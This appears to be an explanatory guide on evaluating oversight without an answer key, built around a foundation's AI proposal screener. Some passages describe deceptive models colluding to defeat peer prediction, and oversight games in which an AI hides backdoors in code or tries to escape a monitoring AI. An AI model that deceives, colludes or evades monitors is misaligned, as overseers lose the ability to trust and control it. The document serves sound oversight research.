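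AI models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would match a third of the time. The 60% isn't directly comparable with c, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. More worryingly for oversight, larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

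To test whether peer prediction only rewards similarity to the majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated their deception tests with participants from different model families, and separately with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Larger gaps in capability still made deception easier to detect. Peer prediction also often worked with only two participants, where a majority vote would end in a tie.

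The slides also argue that someone with more information can help a predictor anticipate the answers of people with less. In the circle puzzle, an answer that explains why three is tempting makes it easier to predict that other people will say "three", so it could score well while disagreeing with everyone. A lone overseer therefore has a chance of scoring well, but only if the written answer shows why others will go wrong. Reporting information that bears on the truth but doesn't help predict anyone else's answer adds nothing to the overseer's score. The slides suggest using a large and varied group, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows something, but describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

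Collusion also remains a problem. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, peer prediction penalised a single deceptive model but rewarded deception when two or more were deceptive. A much smaller predictor worked better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Reviewers can agree perfectly without conspiring if they all flag long files and approve short ones without reading them. Surrogate scoring can detect reviewers who give the same verdict on every item, because such reports carry no information, but it can't distinguish a shared shortcut from shared knowledge. Liu and colleagues state that without ground truth, no method can guarantee honest reports if participants have this kind of side information.

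*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studied the same problem in settings such as students grading each other's work. It compared many peer prediction methods with a simpler scheme, in which a trusted evaluator checks a few items at random and participants receive a flat payment for the rest. The simpler scheme gave stronger incentives for honest, careful work and needed fewer checks.

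## Designing and reporting an oversight experiment without an answer key

Suppose a foundation uses an AI system to screen research proposals. The system recommends funding or rejecting each one, and a paid reviewer can overrule it. The foundation wants to know whether the reviewers improve its decisions, but it has no list of the proposals that deserve funding.

### Setting up the comparison

The foundation should start with the decision the result will inform, which is whether to keep paying for review, and then work out how much improvement it needs. If a wrong decision costs $5,000 on average and a review costs $100, review is worth its cost only if it prevents at least two wrong decisions per hundred proposals. The value of oversight must then be at least 2 percentage points.

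For that decision, the main baseline is accepting every recommendation from the AI. Before collecting any data, the foundation should record this baseline, the AI model, its instructions and any other baselines it plans to report. Otherwise someone could later pick the comparison that makes oversight look best, and the choice can matter a lot. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a stronger judge cut the benefit of debate from 14 points to about 3. If the foundation is considering an elaborate procedure such as debate, *Confirmation bias* suggests also comparing it with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for its own recommendation.

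Reviewers should record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This provides the prior baseline and lets the foundation later analyze separately the proposals on which a reviewer's first impression was wrong. *Confirmation bias* calls for experiments on whether extra time helps or hurts in those cases, since people can use it to look for support for what they already believe. Committing to a verdict may also change how reviewers treat the AI's recommendation. To test this, the foundation could collect first verdicts on a random half of the proposals and compare how often reviewers overrule the AI in each half.

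Experimenters should randomize which reviewer gets which proposal, and which proposals go to people working without the AI. The deference baseline needs no separate group, because the AI makes a recommendation on every proposal. The AI's recommendation on a given proposal should stay the same in every condition that uses it. Elasky and colleagues kept their solutions fixed in this way so that a luckier attempt by the AI couldn't be mistaken for better oversight.

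People in the unaided group need the same documents, search tools and time as the others. If the oversight procedure uses extra computing, the AI working alone should get the same amount, for instance to make additional attempts and take a vote. Where the foundation can't make these equal, it can record the hours and computing costs and publish them next to the scores.

The reference could be a panel of experienced researchers who didn't train the reviewers or help build the AI. If two panellists separately judge some of the same proposals, how often they disagree gives a rough estimate of how often the panel is wrong. If nobody understands a whole proposal, several specialists may still be able to judge parts of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) gives formulas for combining a few complete judgments with many partial ones, in which a specialist only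 rules out an answer.

The panel shouldn't know who recommended what. A panellist who knows that a human overruled the AI may side with the human out of loyalty, or with the AI because it is usually right. The simplest solution is to show panellists only the proposal and ask for a verdict. If they also need to see the arguments, someone can rewrite both sides in the same style and put them in random order. Afterwards, the foundation can ask panellists to guess which argument came from the human reviewer. If they guess right much more than half the time, the rewriting didn't hide the source.

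Finally, the foundation should report the results against every baseline it chose, side by side, including the ones that make the reviewers look bad.

### Counting only the disagreements

The foundation needs the panel's verdict only on the proposals where a reviewer and the AI disagree, because the others affect both scores equally. For yes-or-no decisions, this leads to a simple formula. Let d be the disagreement rate and w the share of disagreements on which the reviewer is right. Reviewers then correct an error on a share dw of all proposals and introduce one on a share d(1 − w), so the value of oversight is

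dw − d(1 − w) = d(2w − 1).

If reviewers overrule the AI on 20% of the proposals and are right 60% of the time when they do, the value of oversight is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04, or +4 percentage points.

The foundation may not need the panel, because the value can't exceed d in either direction. If reviewers overrule the AI on only 1% of proposals, they can add at most 1 point, which is less than the 2 points needed to cover their cost.

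*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the same reasoning to decide whether a company can safely replace one AI model with another. In tests on hundreds of model updates, 56% of the harmless ones passed without any expert labels because the old and new models disagreed so rarely. For updates that needed labels, labelling only the disagreements took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling a random sample of all cases.

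Researchers at the medical device company Medtronic used the method to compare two versions of an AI model that checks recordings from patients' implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat (Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad, 2023, *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*). The versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. The published figures imply that the new version was right on about 280 of the 307, so its accuracy across all the recordings was about 5.9 percentage points higher than the old version's.

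Disagreements alone don't show how accurate either version is. Musgrove and colleagues took the old version's accuracy from an earlier study, in which it correctly cleared 72.7% of the recordings without atrial fibrillation. They added the measured improvement of 14.8 points to get 87.5% for the new version. The new version scored a similar 88.9% on a separate set of 1,372 recordings that experts labelled in full, but the old version scored 81.4% on that set, so the improvement was only 7.5 points, about half as large as in the first set. The two sets came from different patients, and the value of replacing the model evidently depended on the patients.

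### Where the shortcut fails

With more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong when they disagree. If x is the share of disagreements on which the baseline is right, the value of oversight becomes d(w − x). The same formula also works for proposals on which either decision would be defensible, if w counts only the cases where the reviewer's decision is the only acceptable one and x counts only those where the AI's decision is.

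The shortcut of labeling only the disagreements also fails for some scores other than accuracy. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of which are truly positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items. The first calls all three positive, but only one is, so the second is 10 points more accurate regardless of the correct labels for the other seven. Both classifiers call three of those seven positive and four negative. If the three remaining positive items are all among the four they called negative, the first classifier has the better F1 score, 0.20 against 0. If they are the three that both called positive, the second has the better score, 0.86 against 0.80. Comparing F1 scores therefore requires labeling some of the agreements too.

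Balachandran also excludes probability scores and open-ended work that a judge rates. If a reviewer and an AI both recommend funding, one with 60% confidence and the other with 95%, their Brier losses differ. When scoring probabilities, the evaluator can therefore skip only the items whose probability the overseer left unchanged.

### How many proposals and how many verdicts

The next question is how large the experiment has to be. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses a standard approximation for comparing two systems on the same n items. The smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect is about

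2.8 × √(d/n).

"Reliably" means that if the true difference is this large, the result will be statistically significant 80% of the time. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80%. For a difference of 4 points with d = 20%, n has to be about 980. The panel only has to judge the disagreements, which will be about 196 of those proposals.

The number of verdicts depends only on w, while the number of proposals also depends on d.

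| Disagreement rate | Reviewer right when they disagree | Value of oversight | Proposals needed | Panel verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | +8 points | 245 | 49 |
| 20% | 60% | +4 points | 980 | 196 |
| 20% | 55% | +2 points | 3,920 | 785 |
| 5% | 60% | +1 point | 3,920 | 196 |

These figures hold only if the panel is always right. If it errs independently on 15% of proposals, the measured value falls to 0.7 times its size, from 4 points to 2.8. The foundation then needs about 2,000 proposals and 400 verdicts.

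Once the verdicts are in, the McNemar test shows whether chance could explain the result. It subtracts the AI's wins from the reviewers' wins and divides by the square root of the number of disagreements. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant. With 196 disagreements, the square root is 14, so the reviewers need at least 112 wins to the AI's 84, a difference of 28, and 28/14 = 2. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends either this simple version or the mid-*p* variant, and advises against the widely used exact version because it misses too many real differences.

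The choice of version matters most in small experiments. With the exact test, an overseer who changes five decisions and gets all five right has not shown a significant improvement (p = 0.06), but with mid-*p* the same result is significant (p = 0.03). *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a 60-task experiment using the exact test would detect a true 5-point improvement only about 8% of the time.

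Using the same items for both sides of the comparison greatly reduces the number of items needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of language models and found that a paired comparison typically needed less than half as many items as the formula for separate samples gives.

If the experiment finds no significant difference, the foundation should say how large a difference it could have missed. Elasky and colleagues did this for the two pairings in which they found no significant gain from debate. They could reliably detect gains of about 3.3 points in one and 4.6 in the other, so debate may still have produced smaller gains in both.

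### When some disagreements stay unsettled

If nobody can judge the disagreements, the value of oversight in the example could be between −20 and +20 points. A plausible range for w narrows these bounds. If similar reviewers have been right on 45% to 65% of past disagreements, and the foundation assumes the same holds for these, the value is between −2 and +6 points.

A panel that settles only some of the disagreements also narrows the range. Suppose the reviewers and the AI disagree on 200 of 1,000 proposals. The panel sides with the reviewers on 80 and with the AI on 40, but can't reach a verdict on the other 80. The reviewers are then right on between 80 and 160 of the 200, so the value is between −4 and +12 points. The panel probably settled the easier cases, and reviewers may do worse on the rest, so the foundation can't assume that those would also split two to one, which would give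 +6.7. To be sure that the value is positive, the foundation needs verdicts in the reviewers' favour on 21 of the unsettled proposals.

### Testing a measure on answers that someone has hidden

If the foundation can't afford a panel and wants to use agreement among AI models, or another measure that needs no correct answers, it should first find out whether that measure works. It can do this with tasks that have an answer key, keeping the key hidden from everyone involved. The foundation would test several oversight procedures, rank them with the measure and only then open the key to see whether the ranking is right. It should test more than three procedures, because a worthless measure will put three in the right order by chance one time in six, but five only one time in 120.

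A measure of oversight can be tested on a procedure that is certain to do harm. The foundation can create one from the real proposals by reversing a random 20% of the AI's recommendations and treating the result as the work of an imaginary reviewer. If the AI is right 70% of the time, only 30% of the reversals are improvements, so the reviewer's true value is 0.2 × (0.6 − 1) = −8 percentage points. A measure that gives this reviewer a positive value isn't fit for use. The test assumes only that the AI is right more than half the time, but it is easier to pass than a test with real reviewers, whose mistakes are rarely so random.

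A measure that works on tasks with an answer key may still fail on tasks without one. Peer prediction, for example, tracked accuracy well in mathematics and badly in the humanities. Overseers may also behave differently. Elasky and colleagues found that judges of logic puzzles mostly went wrong by adopting the proposer's way of seeing the problem, while judges of code mostly went wrong by taking shortcuts. Both tasks had clear answers, and research proposals differ more from either task than the two tasks differ from each other.

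Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that existing oversight procedures will work on such research tasks. First, many procedures break a hard question into easier ones, but some of the smaller questions would still need difficult judgments. Second, the answers would be uncertain and depend on each other, and current procedures have no good way to combine them. Testing a procedure on arithmetic would not reveal either problem.

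Answer keys can also be wrong. While running debates on a set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues noticed that some of the tests didn't match the written task, and they produced a corrected version of the set. If a measure contradicts the key, the evaluator should therefore check a few of the contradictions by hand.

### Planting errors

The foundation can also create known answers by inserting serious flaws into copies of sound proposals, then count how many the reviewers catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used this method to test AI systems that review scientific papers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them combined caught 93.

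The catch rate alone doesn't determine the value of oversight, because reviewers may also reject good work. Suppose that, among proposals the AI wants to fund, reviewers catch 70% of the planted flaws and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. If a share r of these proposals is really flawed, the gain over accepting them all is

0.70r − 0.05(1 − r).

The reviewers' net effect is +10 points if 20% of the proposals are flawed, but −1.25 points if only 5% are. They do more good than harm only if more than about 6.7% are flawed, and we can't learn whether that is true from planted errors. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so nobody can do this calculation for those systems.

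Two other studies did look at false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) also gave each system a clean copy of every paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used planted errors to estimate the share of mistakes that an AI checker finds, and had people check how many of the problems it reported in 60 published papers were real.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. If most flawed proposals fail because of something they leave out, such as a control group, a test built from inserted mistakes will overstate how well reviewers find flaws. Errors from a fixed list of types may also have little to do with a paper's argument, so *FLAWS* (2025) tries to make planted errors more realistic by having a language model identify a paper's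 main claims and write errors that undermine them.

The number of errors also matters, because someone who has found three mistakes in a paper will probably look harder for a fourth. Litvak's papers had ten each on average. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* puts only four in each copy and varies them from subtle to blatant, which at least shows whether an overseer catches only the obvious ones.

### Waiting for some of the answers

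Some proposals will eventually produce results, and the foundation can use these to check its earlier estimate. But the projects that finish first tend to be short and cheap, and reviewers may be better at judging those than ambitious ones. The foundation also faces the selective labels problem, because it sees results only from the proposals it funds.

One solution is to fund a small random sample of the proposals on which the reviewers and the AI disagree, and to follow each funded project to the end. This is expensive, but these projects give the most informative results. The results are still an imperfect measure of a proposal's merit, because luck also affects whether a project succeeds.

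### Games with a built-in winner

Researchers can also avoid the need for an answer key by studying oversight in a game, where something other than an expert's opinion decides who wins. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four such games. In each one, an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control.

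In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. Debate follows the usual format, with the judge as the overseer. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a malicious function in a program, and the overseer tries to spot it. In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while another AI monitors it, and a third model narrates what happens.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, using the Elo system from chess. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which model's answer is better. Overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but less in Backdoor Code.

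From these trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent with a general rating 400 points higher. They assumed that overseers can work in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and that oversight succeeds only if every stage does.

| Game | What decides the winner | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
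| Mafia | The rules of the game | 13.5% |
| Debate | An answer key | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Automated tests and the overseer's verdict | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The AI narrator | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but it is less than 2 percentage points above chance, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates. Engels and colleagues point out this 50% baseline and say that random players almost never win the other games, but that seems wrong for Mafia. If the villagers eliminated someone at random each day, they would find the culprit in 37.5% of games that start with a day and 46.7% of those that start with a night. The 13.5% reported for Mafia may combine several stages, so it isn't directly comparable, but the games clearly have very different baselines. All four figures are also extrapolations, because the largest gap between any two models in the experiments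 was only 274 Elo points.

A game can have a clear winner without measuring oversight. In Backdoor Code, the opponent loses if its malicious program doesn't work, even if the overseer would have approved it. More capable models won more often because they wrote more working backdoors, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. To measure the overseer's value, an evaluator would have to subtract the win rate of an overseer that approves everything from the actual overseer's win rate. The rules also don't penalise false alarms, so an overseer that called every program malicious would never lose.

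In Wargames, the built-in winner is the opinion of another AI judge, the narrator. The narrator was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also played in the games. Its narration had recurring patterns, such as introducing a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma in 12% of the games. Engels and colleagues also caution that acting out an escape in a game is very different from a real escape.

### Harm that overseers add

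The foundation should also report the errors that reviewers introduce, as well as their net effect. In the example with 20% disagreement, a net gain of 4 points means that reviewers correct the AI on 12% of proposals and make the decision worse on 8%. Those errors may be acceptable if spread evenly, but not if reviewers mostly reject good proposals from lesser-known universities.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for human oversight that came out of a 2025 seminar. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and note that overseers can add inaccuracies and biases of their own. Their template for planning oversight therefore covers the risks of the oversight itself as well as those of the AI system. When they applied it to a hiring process with two official overseers, they found that each might leave a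 problem for the other to handle.

Oversight can have three increasingly demanding goals, and each suggests a different baseline. If a person only has to take over when the AI fails, the baseline is a failure that nobody handles. If the person has to detect errors, the baseline is accepting the AI's output. If the person and the AI together have to do better than either does alone, the baseline is whichever of the two does better alone.

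Comparing decisions misses some harms. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so. A hospital might use a risky AI system only because a doctor signs off on its output. If the signature prevents few errors, the right baseline is whatever the hospital did before adopting the system, rather than accepting the AI's output unchecked, because the hospital wouldn't have used the system without the doctor.

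Relying on AI can also erode the skills that overseers need. A week-long experiment will not detect this, so an organisation that keeps its overseers for years should repeat the measurement, including a new test of how well they do without AI.

### Matching the method to the missing answer

The available reference depends largely on why the answer is missing, and the baseline depends on the decision to be made. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each of the four cases.

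| Why the answer is missing | Baseline | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows it yet, as with next year's events | The AI's forecast, unchanged | Outcomes for a random set of questions chosen at the start; until then, forecasts from a separate skilled group | Average difference in Brier loss on the same questions |
| It costs too much to establish for every item, as with bugs in code | The AI's output plus any checks already in place | A thorough, blinded investigation of a random sample of disagreements | d(2w − 1), with severe misses listed separately |
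| Experts dispute it, as with research proposals | The AI's recommendation, and the same number of hours of unaided expert work | Several independent experts who mark every decision they would accept | d(w − x), calculated for each expert and reported as a range |
| Nobody can ever observe it, as with people a judge didn't release | The same decision-maker without the AI's advice, with chance deciding which cases get it | The outcomes that are observable in both groups | Difference in total errors where the unknown part cancels, and upper and lower bounds where it doesn't |
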